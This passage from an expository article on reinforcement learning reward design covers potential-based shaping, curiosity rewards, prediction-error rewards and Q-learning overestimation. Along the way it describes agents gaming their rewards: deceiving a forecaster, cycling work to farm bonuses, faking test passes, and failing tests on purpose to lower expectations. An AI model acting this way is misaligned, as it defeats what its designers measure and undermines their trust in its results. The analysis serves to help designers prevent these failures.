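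When the potential is a fixed value estimate V, the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the signed temporal-difference error. If V is the optimal value function, each action's average shaped reward is its optimal advantage.

For a learner that keeps a table of values, shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. The shaped value of each state is the true value minus Φ, so a table of zeros under the shaped reward corresponds to a table of Φ under the true reward. The potential is a first guess that experience can correct. A poor guess can slow learning considerably, but it doesn't change the policy the agent should eventually reach.

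Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rely on it. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that this part of the proof needs an assumption about the environment's transitions. The notes also trace the positive result to work by Porteus in 1975.

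In a known environment, other changes can be harmless. For example, a designer could penalize an action that was already a mistake. The best policy would stay the same, though the ranking of worse policies might change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

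### A forecast that rises before a failure

Suppose an agent writes a computer program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. A forecaster puts the chance of success at 0.2 at the start, then at 0.5, then at 0.9, but the program fails.

The agent receives 0.3 for the first rise and 0.4 for the second. When the episode ends, the potential drops to 0 and the agent loses 0.9, so its total is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.2. If the program had passed, the agent would have received another 1, for a total of 0.8. In both cases the total is the outcome minus the first forecast.

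If the designer's code stops computing the bonus once the episode ends, the final subtraction never happens, and the failed program now earns 0.7.

| | Program fails | Program passes |
|---|---|---|
| With the final subtraction | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Without it | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The error matters when the agent chooses between approaches, even though passing still earns 1 more than failing in each row. Suppose a sound approach has a 40% chance of success and its last forecast is a correct 0.4. Without the final subtraction, it earns 0.2 for the rise in the forecast and an average of 0.4 for the outcome, or 0.6 in total. An approach that always fails but looks 90% likely to succeed earns 0.7, so the agent prefers it. With the final subtraction, the sound approach earns 0.2 on average and the deceptive one earns −0.2.

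### Potentials at the end of an episode

Grześ traced this problem to the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which disappears in an endless run but remains when a run ends. The agent's choices determine the state in which the run ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

His example has two goals. The first has no reward but a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent earns 1,000γ for reaching the first goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, it earns 900 for the first goal and 109 for the second.

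Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal, since the agent never makes them. But the reward for moving into the goal also depends on the goal's potential. Grześ initially proposed giving no shaping reward for that last move, but later concluded that this doesn't solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can exist one step earlier. The agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the goal, as the agent with the failed program kept its 0.7.

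His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including runs that the designer cuts off at a time limit, which can end in almost any state. A state needs a potential of zero only in runs that stop there, and can keep its normal potential in runs that pass through it. Some learners treat the time limit as an interruption and add their own estimate of the reward that would have followed. If that estimate already allows for the later loss of potential, the final state should keep its normal potential, because setting it to zero would count the loss twice.

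When potentials are negative, setting the final potential to zero can add a large reward for a fall. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, so it starts at −1,000. An agent that falls off 700 metres from the goal has earned 300 for its progress, and the rule adds another 700 when it falls. This doesn't favour falling, because every run receives the same 1,000 in shaping reward whether or not it reaches the goal. Without the addition, an agent that fell 100 metres from the goal would earn 600 more than one that fell 700 metres from it. That could make riding recklessly more attractive than riding carefully with a better chance of arriving.

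A nonzero terminal potential is safe in the special case where there is no discounting, every run ends at a goal, and all goals have the same potential, because each run then gains the same constant. It is no longer safe when γ is below 1, because a positive constant is worth more to an agent that finishes sooner.

The same rule explains how a fixed reward for every step can distort a task that ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. This reward is harmless in an endless task. In a task that ends, potential-based shaping would give a reward of 10 on the last step, when the potential goes from −10 to zero. If the agent gets only the usual 1 on that step, it has a reason to delay the end.

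Terminal potentials also matter when several agents learn together. Grześ used a game in which two players move twice and reach a shared outcome of 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, no pair of strategies that leads to −10 is stable, because one player can do better by switching strategies. With a sufficiently large terminal potential on the −10 outcome, a pair that leads there becomes stable. For instance, a potential of 30 without discounting raises that outcome's total reward to 20, which is more than either of the other outcomes gives.

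A nonzero potential at the end of a path is useful in R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans within it. R-max treats any state it hasn't explored enough as an end point with an imaginary high value. Potentials on familiar states cancel within the plan and don't affect exploration, but potentials on unexplored states remain, so a designer can use them to direct the agent to the most promising of those states. Earlier work had required every potential to be at least as high as the state's true value. Grześ found an extra term in the derivation of that requirement and showed that non-negative potentials on unexplored states are enough to keep the algorithm optimistic, provided that known terminal states have zero potential.

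### Paying only for rises

The bicycle agent earned reward for progress and lost none for moving away. The same problem arises if a designer replaces every negative change in a forecast with zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging the agent. In the programming example, the agent can repeatedly write and delete the working part. Each time the forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent earns 0.7, and it loses nothing when the forecast falls back. Ten cycles earn 7, which is seven times the reward for passing the tests.

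Reducing the penalty has a similar effect. If the penalty for a fall is half the reward for an equal rise, the agent still gains 0.35 per cycle. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster would not prevent this, because the chance of success really falls when the agent deletes its work and recovers when the agent restores it.

### Leaving out the discount factor

Designers may also write the bonus as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a more natural measure of change. This is correct for an agent that doesn't discount, but a discounting agent counts each loss slightly less than the matching gain because the gain comes first.

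Take two states with potentials of 0 and 1, and an agent that starts in the first and alternates between them forever. Its bonuses are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and their discounted total is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

Without the discount factor in the bonus, the total is about 0.53 at γ = 0.9. With it, the bonuses are γ, −1, γ, −1 and so on, and the total is γ − γ + γ³ − γ³ + … = 0.

We can find the size of the error by subtracting the correct bonus from the incorrect one:

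[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

So leaving out the discount factor adds a reward for the level of the potential, with a weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives a bonus of 1% of the potential of each state it enters. An agent that can stay in a state with a potential of 1 does even better than one that alternates, because its total discounted bonus is 1.

This small reward for the level can be enough to make an agent linger. When the forecasts in the chain of squares are correct, the direct route earns 0.18 under the faulty formula and shuttling back and forth earns 0.14, so the agent still walks to the goal. But if the forecaster overrates all three squares by 6%, shuttling earns slightly more. Under the correct formula, the direct route would stay ahead by 0.81 however wrong the forecasts were.

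### Forecasts that change while the agent works

A value network or reward model often continues to train while the agent learns, so its forecast for a given state may change. The course notes credit Devlin and Kudenko, in 2012, with extending the theorem to potentials that vary over time. The bonus becomes

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The proof works as before provided that the amount the agent loses when it leaves a state is the amount credited when it arrived, with the usual discounting.

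The reward code has to store the old forecast so that it can subtract the same number later. Suppose the forecaster rates a half-finished program at 0.9 when the agent reaches it, then trains on new data and lowers the rating to 0.4. If the code subtracts the new rating when the agent moves on, the agent gains 0.9, loses only 0.4, and keeps 0.5. An agent that could influence the forecaster would gain reward by raising a rating just before arriving and lowering it just before leaving.

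With stored forecasts and a terminal potential of zero, the agent can't increase its total reward over a whole episode by inflating forecasts, even if it controls the forecaster completely. Suppose the forecasts in the programming example are 0.2 and then 0.5, and the agent then deceives the forecaster into rating a program that will fail at 0.99. The agent gains 0.3 and 0.49, then loses 0.99 when the program fails, so its total is still −0.2. The later loss cancels the gains whatever made the forecast high, including chance errors and correct forecasts of a success that the agent never completes.

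The first forecast is an exception if the agent can affect it. The total reward is the outcome minus that forecast, so an agent would gain by making a task look hopeless before starting it. Normally it can't, because the forecaster rates the task before the agent acts. But if the forecaster learns from earlier episodes, poor results in those episodes may lower the next starting forecast. An agent trained to maximise each episode's reward separately has no incentive to exploit this, but one trained on its total reward across many episodes might. The designer can prevent this by treating those episodes as one long run and carrying the potential over from each episode to the next.

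The agent must also be unable to alter the stored forecasts or the measurement of the outcome. The theorem guarantees only that shaping won't change the ranking given by the underlying reward. If the agent can make a failing program appear to pass its tests, it can still collect the reward for passing.

If a run never ends, the forecasts need a limit. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can make the forecast double at every step. Each step then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 times the current forecast. The forecast grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so the total discounted reward grows without limit. This can't happen if the forecast is a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1, but a value network's output may have no upper limit.

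Without discounting, even a forecast with a fixed ceiling can reward delay if the agent can prevent the episode from ending. An agent that raises the forecast from 0.2 to 0.9 and stops there keeps its reward of 0.7 indefinitely. If it finishes, its expected total reward is its true chance of success minus 0.2, so it does better by waiting whenever that chance is below 0.9. A deadline with a final subtraction removes this incentive. Discounting also removes it, because the correct formula then subtracts (1 − γ) × 0.9 from the agent's reward for each step it waits.

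In 2024, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell applied potential-based shaping to intrinsic motivation, the extra reward that designers give agents for exploring and learning. They let the potential depend on what the agent has learned as well as on its physical situation. They proved that such bonuses can't cause reward hacking when training optimises the agent's whole learning process. They also proved a similar result for ordinary reinforcement learning if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. One such potential is the share of a building that the agent has mapped. The agent can earn a bonus by visiting new rooms, but it can earn no more once it has mapped the whole building.

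### The learner has to count the whole return

All these results assume that the agent optimises its full return. Suppose it instead counts only its next two rewards and has two ways to write a program, both starting from a forecast of 0.2. A showy approach raises the forecast to 0.9 in two steps, but the program ultimately fails. A steady approach raises it to only 0.4 in two steps, but the program ultimately passes. The showy approach has a full return of −0.2 and the steady one 0.8. Over the first two steps, however, the showy approach earns 0.7 and the steady one 0.2, so the agent picks the showy one. An agent that counts only its next reward is the extreme case of this problem.

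The bicycle example with negative potentials is even more vulnerable. Falling off immediately would give a short-sighted agent 1,000 points at once, while riding towards the goal would give it only a few per step.

An agent designed to optimise its full return may behave in much the same way early in training. It has to learn from experience that a high potential leads to a later loss, and it may keep pursuing high forecasts until its value estimates reflect this. The theorem identifies the policies that are best under the shaped reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find one in the available training time. The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one the agent uses, or the bonus will again partly reward the level of the potential rather than changes in it.

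### When the outcome comes too late

The final subtraction makes shaping safe, but it also prevents the forecast from replacing an outcome that nobody observes. Suppose a firm trains an agent to plan ten-year projects but ends each training episode after one year. If the terminal potential is zero, every plan receives the same total shaping reward, and the result that would distinguish good plans from bad ones hasn't arrived. The agent can learn only from any true reward it earned in the first year.

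The firm could leave the last forecast in place. Without discounting, the agent's total shaping reward would then be

Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

which is the forecast after one year minus the forecast at the start. Going back and forth still earns nothing, because only the first and last forecasts count. But a last forecast that is too high, through chance or through the agent's own actions, now raises the agent's total, and no later result corrects it. The same choice arises with step scores for language models, which engineers can compute as differences in potential. If training stops before the outcome is known, either the last forecast cancels and teaches the agent nothing, or it remains and the agent can profit from its errors.

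## Rewarding prediction error

A designer who can't wait for the outcome can reward the gap between a forecast and what happens next, which the agent can measure at every step. A curiosity reward increases with the size of the gap, while a signed reward is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. Both are called prediction error, but they give an agent very different incentives.

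If a slot machine gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal chance, the correct forecast is 0, and each pull produces an error of 1 or −1. An agent rewarded for the signed error earns nothing on average, while one rewarded for the size of the error earns 1 per pull for as long as it plays.

### Paying an agent to be surprised

Curiosity rewards usually depend on predictions of observations rather than of value. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and gets a reward when the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions should show where the agent still has something to learn, and the reward should shrink as it learns. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) made the reward proportional to the model's error.

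Predicting every pixel of a camera image is hard, and much of the detail doesn't matter. In 2017, Pathak and co-authors had the model predict a small set of features instead. They learned these features by training a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Features that help with this task describe things the agent can affect and tend to leave out scenery it can't.

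Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The reward was the surprisal of the next observation's features,

−ln p(next features | observation, action)

which they measured in practice as a squared error. With Pathak's features, the agents scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they never received those points as reward. They also learned to stay alive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tracks the score because game designers lead players onward with new things to see. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the link failed and curious agents could do worse than random ones.

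### The noisy television

Suppose a room contains a light that is always on and a screen that shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step. The agent already knows that the coin is fair, but at first it gives the light a 50% chance of being on. After n visits it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), following a standard rule for learning a probability from counts. Surprisal calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

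| Visit | Surprisal of the light | Surprisal of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.693 |
| Total over 100 visits | 4.6 | 69.3 |

The reward for the light falls towards zero, while the reward for the coin stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Adding more lights to the room only delays the problem. Fifty such lights would give a total reward of 34.7 nats on the first visit, but from the 72nd visit their total would be less than the reward for the coin.

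The screen can also draw an agent away from a true reward. Burda and colleagues added curiosity, with a weight of 0.01, to the scores of five Atari games, and it helped in four of them. Suppose an agent has the same weight and a discount factor of 0.99, and a goal 50 steps away along a familiar route gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Going to the goal is worth about 0.61. Watching the coin forever is worth 0.01 × 0.693/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.69, so the agent watches the coin.

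The world model in this example is correct to forecast 50%. The agent stays where correct forecasts leave the most uncertainty, and a more accurate model would not change this. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model, or one that has only partial information, can cause the same behaviour even in an environment with no randomness.

The researchers hadn't seen this happen in their games, so they built a test. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from a goal that gave a reward of 1. Agents without curiosity never found the goal in any trial, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

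Pathak's features also fail when the agent has the remote control. The picture then depends on the agent's action, so features that identify the action have to describe the screen.

### Rewarding novelty instead

Random network distillation, which Burda and three co-authors introduced later in 2018, changes what the agent has to predict. A network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The correct numbers for a given observation never change, so both faces of the coin soon become familiar and stop producing reward, even though the agent can't predict which will come next.

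Real static is harder to handle because almost every picture is new. An agent can avoid this problem by applying the method to its position instead of to what it sees, or by counting its visits to each place. Either way, it gets the same reward for two equally unfamiliar places, even if it can learn a great deal in one and nothing in the other.

### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed rewarding an agent for making its predictions more reliable. An agent makes no lasting progress at predicting a fair coin, so a screen showing coin flips should stop giving reward. In a test environment with random transitions, this system could outperform earlier ones that used methods such as random search.

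A simple way to measure progress is to compare the model's error on an observation before and after training on it. This can reward memorising as if it were learning. Suppose the model assigns heads a probability of 50% for a fair coin, the coin lands heads, and one training step raises that probability to 55%. The surprisal of that toss drops from 0.693 to 0.598, so the agent receives a reward of 0.095. But the model is now slightly worse, because its expected surprisal on the next toss has risen from 0.693 to 0.698, and the agent can get a similar reward by watching another toss.

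Forgetting can create another loop. If learning about one room makes the network forget another, an agent can alternate between them and earn a reward for relearning each, because it isn't penalized for the accuracy it loses elsewhere. The bicycle agent was similarly rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for riding away.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) dealt with the memorising problem by training an extra network to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would typically make. The reward is that typical error minus the current model's error. On a fair coin, the two are equal on average, so chance gains and losses cancel.

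They tested this in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, in a quiet version and two noisy ones. One noisy version had a wall that showed random static, and the other replaced the agent's view with a random photograph when it stood idle. Agents rewarded for progress visited 1,348 positions on average across the three versions, about 95 more than agents using the next best method. In the quiet version, agents rewarded for distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

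Their hill-driving task shows a clearer trade-off. Five runs of each method gave these averages for the share of position and speed combinations that the agent visited:

| Reward | Quiet version | Version with a noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

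The collapse of Pathak's method is too large to be due to chance, but learning progress beat disagreement by less than the spread between runs. When there was no noise, learning progress explored less than both other methods.

### Rewarding information gain

Information gain is a more principled measure. It is the change in the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns that it is fair, an information gain of 0.693 nats. Each later toss still has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, but the agent learns nothing more about the coin and gets no reward.

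Formally, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's old beliefs to its new ones:

IG = Σ p(θ | data) ln [p(θ | data)/p(θ)]

where θ ranges over the possible descriptions of the environment. Calculating this requires a probability for every possible setting of the model, and Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations are expensive and hard to apply to images. Training several models and rewarding their disagreement is a common substitute. On a fair coin the models should all settle on 50% and agree, but the designer has to pay for several models, and if they share a mistake their agreement hides it.

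Hou and colleagues proved that their progress reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and that the reward is zero when the gain is zero. The proof assumes that errors follow a simple noise model. Because the result gives only a lower bound on the reward, a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned much.

Even an exact measure of information gain would reward useless knowledge. An agent could earn reward by memorising the number plates in a car park, and in a large enough car park it could keep doing so for a long time.

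### Subtracting the noise

A designer can also estimate how much of the error no amount of learning will remove, and reward only the rest. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, had the model predict its own noise as well as the next observation. The reward is

squared error − λ × predicted variance

where λ sets the size of the correction. On a fair coin coded as 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero once the agent has estimated it correctly.

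A reward with a noise estimate can still favour noise at first. Hou and colleagues compared a handwritten digit that always led to the same image with one that led to a random digit. The reward with a noise estimate favoured the random digit for a while and took about 400 steps to fall to zero for both. The progress reward took about 150 steps.

Bhaskara and Wang (*Curiosity-Critic*, 2026) started from a reward for reducing the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far, which would also penalize the agent when its model forgets. Calculating this reward at every step takes too much computation, so they derived a simpler one, the current error minus the error that would remain after training had finished, and trained a small network, the critic, to estimate the remaining error. The simpler reward doesn't penalize forgetting as it happens, so an agent can again earn reward by returning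 to something its model has forgotten.

They tested it on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and moved for 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable cells across five runs, and the share of late training steps that the agent spent in those cells. An untrained model would have an error of about 7.

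| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |
| Error minus critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

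Agents rewarded for raw prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Agents rewarded for one-step progress did worse than agents given no reward, as the memorising problem would suggest. Random movement was an unusually strong baseline because the grid had no obstacles and the learnable cells were next to the starting point. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for visit counts to time wasted among noisy cells, but the agents rewarded for visit counts spent more time in the learnable half than the random agents did, so something else must have contributed.

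If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that corrects the estimate, but if the critic overestimates the noise, the agent stays away and the estimate may never improve. In this test, the agents took 30% of their actions at random, which would have brought them back to some of the cells whose noise the critic had overestimated. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method on anything larger than the grid.

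### Paying for results that beat expectations

The signed error r + γV(s′) − V(s) gives a television no such hold over the agent, since good and bad surprises cancel on average once the values are right. It also preserves the agent's choices within an episode. If the value function stays fixed and assigns zero to the end of the run, the discounted errors add up to

G − V(s₀)

by the cancellation that makes shaping safe, and the agent can't change V(s₀) once the episode has begun.

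Expectations usually come from earlier episodes, though, and an agent that plans across episodes can influence those. Suppose an agent scores 10 on a task if it tries and 0 if it doesn't. It takes ten unrewarded tests, and the designer uses the average score as the expectation for ten rewarded tasks. If the agent tries throughout, the expectation is 10 and it earns no reward. If it fails every test on purpose and then tries on the rewarded tasks, the expectation is 0 and it earns 10 on each task, or 100 in total.

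Updating the expectation after each paid task limits this gain. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent that failed the tests earns 10, then 5, then 2.5, and its total approaches 20. In general, each update moves the expectation by the learning rate α times the error, so the total undiscounted reward over any number of episodes is

(last expectation − first expectation)/α

An agent therefore can't gain by repeatedly failing and recovering, because each failure loses as much reward as the recovery earns. But it has little reason to perform well before the last few tasks. Over 100 rewarded tasks that start from an expectation of 0, an agent that always tries earns a signed reward of 20 and a true reward of 1,000, while one that tries only in the last ten earns a signed reward of 19.98 and a true reward of 100. Discounting later tasks would give the agent some reason to start trying sooner.

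Failing on purpose increases total reward if the expectation falls faster than it rises. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 after a disappointment and 0.1 after a success. An agent that expects 10 fails once, loses 10, and lowers its expectation to 5. It then earns 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on for its usual performance, up to a total of 50. Reducing the penalty for disappointments would create a similar gain.

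### Redish's model of addiction

Some researchers use the signed error to model how animals and people learn. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, appears to carry a similar signal. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, describes the experiments behind this idea. A monkey's dopamine cells at first respond when fruit juice arrives. Once the monkey has learned that a visual cue predicts the juice, the cells respond to the cue instead.

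In 2004, Redish proposed that addictive drugs produce a prediction error that learning can't cancel. His model starts from the ordinary error, which *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* gives as

δ = γ^d [R(t) + V(t)] − V(t − 1)

where d is the delay before the reward R arrives. Redish added a term D for the dopamine that the drug releases directly:

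δ = max{γ^d [R(t) + V(t)] − V(t − 1) + D, D}

The error is always at least D, so each use raises the value of whatever preceded it by at least the learning rate times D. As an example, suppose a reward of 1 ends the episode, there is no discounting, and the learning rate and D are both 0.5.

| Use | Value with an ordinary reward | Drug effect without the minimum | Drug effect with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
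| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.31 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 1.625 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 25.6 |

The middle column shows that adding D alone doesn't cause runaway growth. Without the minimum, the drug acts like an ordinary reward of 1.5, and the error disappears once the agent expects that much. Adding the minimum makes the value rise by 0.25 per use without limit. The value exceeds 10 after the 38th use, and the agent would then choose the drug over an alternative that really is worth 10.

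In recordings from animals that give themselves cocaine, dopamine responds to both the signal and the drug, which supports part of the model. Results in people have been less clear. *Disordered gambling* raises a more basic objection. The model implies that only drugs can create this kind of addiction, yet gambling uses no drug and seems to involve similar learning. So even if the model is right about drugs, it can't be a complete account of addiction.

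### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They trained simulated agents on a reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the true reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level the designer chooses. The agents moved around a small grid with walls, looking for food worth 1 and avoiding poison worth −1. For each environment, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that maximized true reward over an agent's lifetime. The table shows the average for the best agent of each kind.

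| Environment | True reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands somewhere random after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the reward for empty squares negative. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an agent that finds nothing receives −0.95, so it lowers its estimate for that square and tries another. An agent trained on only the true reward gets 0 on every empty square and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

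Both added parts, comparison and expectation, helped when the food moved because they kept the agent from valuing the old location too highly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the food square approached 100 for an agent trained on the true reward, 5 with comparison, and 1.04 with comparison and expectation. An agent that values the square at 100 needs many visits without finding food before it looks elsewhere.

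The gains depended on careful settings. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 earned 0.1 on every empty square, so its subjective reward, f, stayed positive even though it would probably never find the food. Even the best fixed level, which was only 0.001, caused problems in a larger grid where eating returned the agent to its starting point. Each visit to a starting square slightly lowered the agent's estimate of that square's value, and eventually the agent began to avoid the food so that it wouldn't be sent back. From the square beside the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one.

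These failures came from how the agents learned, since subtracting the same ρ at every step of an endless task doesn't change which policy is best. The expectation term does something more lasting. It subtracts the current value but leaves out the value of the next state, so the errors don't cancel as they would with the full signed error. Solving for the values at which learning stops shows that the agent behaves as if its discount factor were

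γ/(1 + w₂)

At γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1, the effective discount factor is 0.495. A reward of 10 five steps away is worth about 0.3, so the agent prefers a reward of 1 now. Without the expectation term, the distant reward would be worth 9.5. Such steep discounting can help an agent when the food keeps moving, but the agent would do badly on a task that requires giving up reward now for a larger reward much later.

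Better performance also came with lower subjective reward. In one experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs drifted. Agents with a steadily rising aspiration level earned 34,609 in true reward, against 32,220 for agents with no aspiration level, but their subjective reward kept falling. When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison lowered subjective reward without improving performance. In a simpler version with fixed payoffs, a standard exploration rule that favours uncertain options outperformed the best agents that used comparison, 4,876 to 4,796. This suggests that part of the benefit in the grids came from getting agents that explored poorly to explore more.

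Dubey and colleagues set the weights and aspiration levels themselves, and they list the agents' inability to adjust them as a limitation. The experiments show that a low aspiration level can produce high subjective reward alongside poor results, but they don't test whether an agent would learn to lower its own aspiration level to get that reward.

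## How an expectation comes to be too high

A forecast can be too high because of chance errors, or because the agent has influenced the forecaster or its evidence. More data usually corrects chance errors, but it may not help if the agent controls the data. Even a forecaster that is right on average can give an agent bad incentives, depending on how the reward is calculated from its forecasts.

### Choosing the highest of many estimates

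Suppose ten actions are each worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. With two actions the highest averages 0.56, and with 100 it averages 2.51.

In general, the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the expected values:

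E[max Q(a)] ≥ max E[Q(a)]

*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives this overestimation from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. The problem is older than reinforcement learning, and *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) traces it to a 1961 paper by Clark on order statistics.

The bias almost disappears when one action is clearly the best. If one of two actions is worth 3 more than the other, the higher estimate exceeds the better action's value by only about 0.009 on average, because the errors rarely change which estimate is higher.

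Choosing the action with the highest estimate can be sensible even though that estimate is too high. Suppose the true values of the ten actions vary as much as the errors do, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, and the action it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average. Half of the estimate is error, but the agent still does better than one that chooses at random, which would average 0.

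Selection does more harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose an agent knows that one action is worth exactly 1, and its estimates of ten other actions, each worth 0, have a standard deviation of 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten is estimated above 1, so the agent usually gives up a sure reward of 1 for an action worth 0.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

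Q-learning, which dates from 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The same estimates determine which action looks best and how much it is worth, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates the target. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) credits Thrun and Schwartz with showing, in 1993, how this leads to overestimation.

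Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose every state has ten actions, all rewards are 0, and a neural network adds a new error with a standard deviation of 1 to every estimate. The true values are all 0, but selecting the highest estimate overstates a state's value by 1.54 on average. That excess, multiplied by γ, is added to the estimates for the previous state, where selection adds another 1.54. At γ = 0.9, the total approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4.

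The errors don't have to come from random rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) considers a state with m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero, so the estimates are right on average within that state. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1))

With two actions and C = 1, one estimate must be 1 too high and the other 1 too low, so the maximum is 1 too high. The guaranteed minimum overestimation falls as the number of actions, m, increases, and is 0.33 with ten actions. In the paper's experiments, however, the overestimation grew with the number of actions.

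New experience corrects inflated estimates, as it did for the overrated square in the chain. An agent tends to try the actions it overestimates, and the results bring its estimates down. It may avoid an action it underestimates, however, and never discover the error. Correction can be slow when a neural network produces the estimates, because adjusting one estimate also changes others.

### When no new experience arrives

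The correction stops if the agent learns from a fixed dataset, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Suppose an online shop has shown customers its usual page thousands of times, and half of them bought something. It has also tried nine other pages once each, all of which would sell to only 30% of customers. The chance that at least one of the nine made a sale is 96%. If one did, an agent that relies on the recorded averages gives that page a success rate of 100% and chooses it over the usual one.

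If the agent could show the page to more customers, its estimate would soon fall towards 30%. But rereading the old records only repeats the one lucky sale. An agent that uses a neural network may even prefer an action that never appears in the data, because nothing in the data contradicts its guess about that action.

Training that always stops at a bootstrapped value has the same weakness. Suppose the firm that trains an agent on ten-year projects in one-year episodes keeps the last forecast as part of the reward. If ten equally good plans have forecasts with a standard error of £1 million, the highest forecast will be £1.54 million too high on average. The second year's results never arrive to correct it, so the agent can receive the excess reward each time it repeats that plan, unless the forecaster's error changes between episodes.

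### Double and conservative estimates

In 2010, van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other says what it is worth, so the target becomes

r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)

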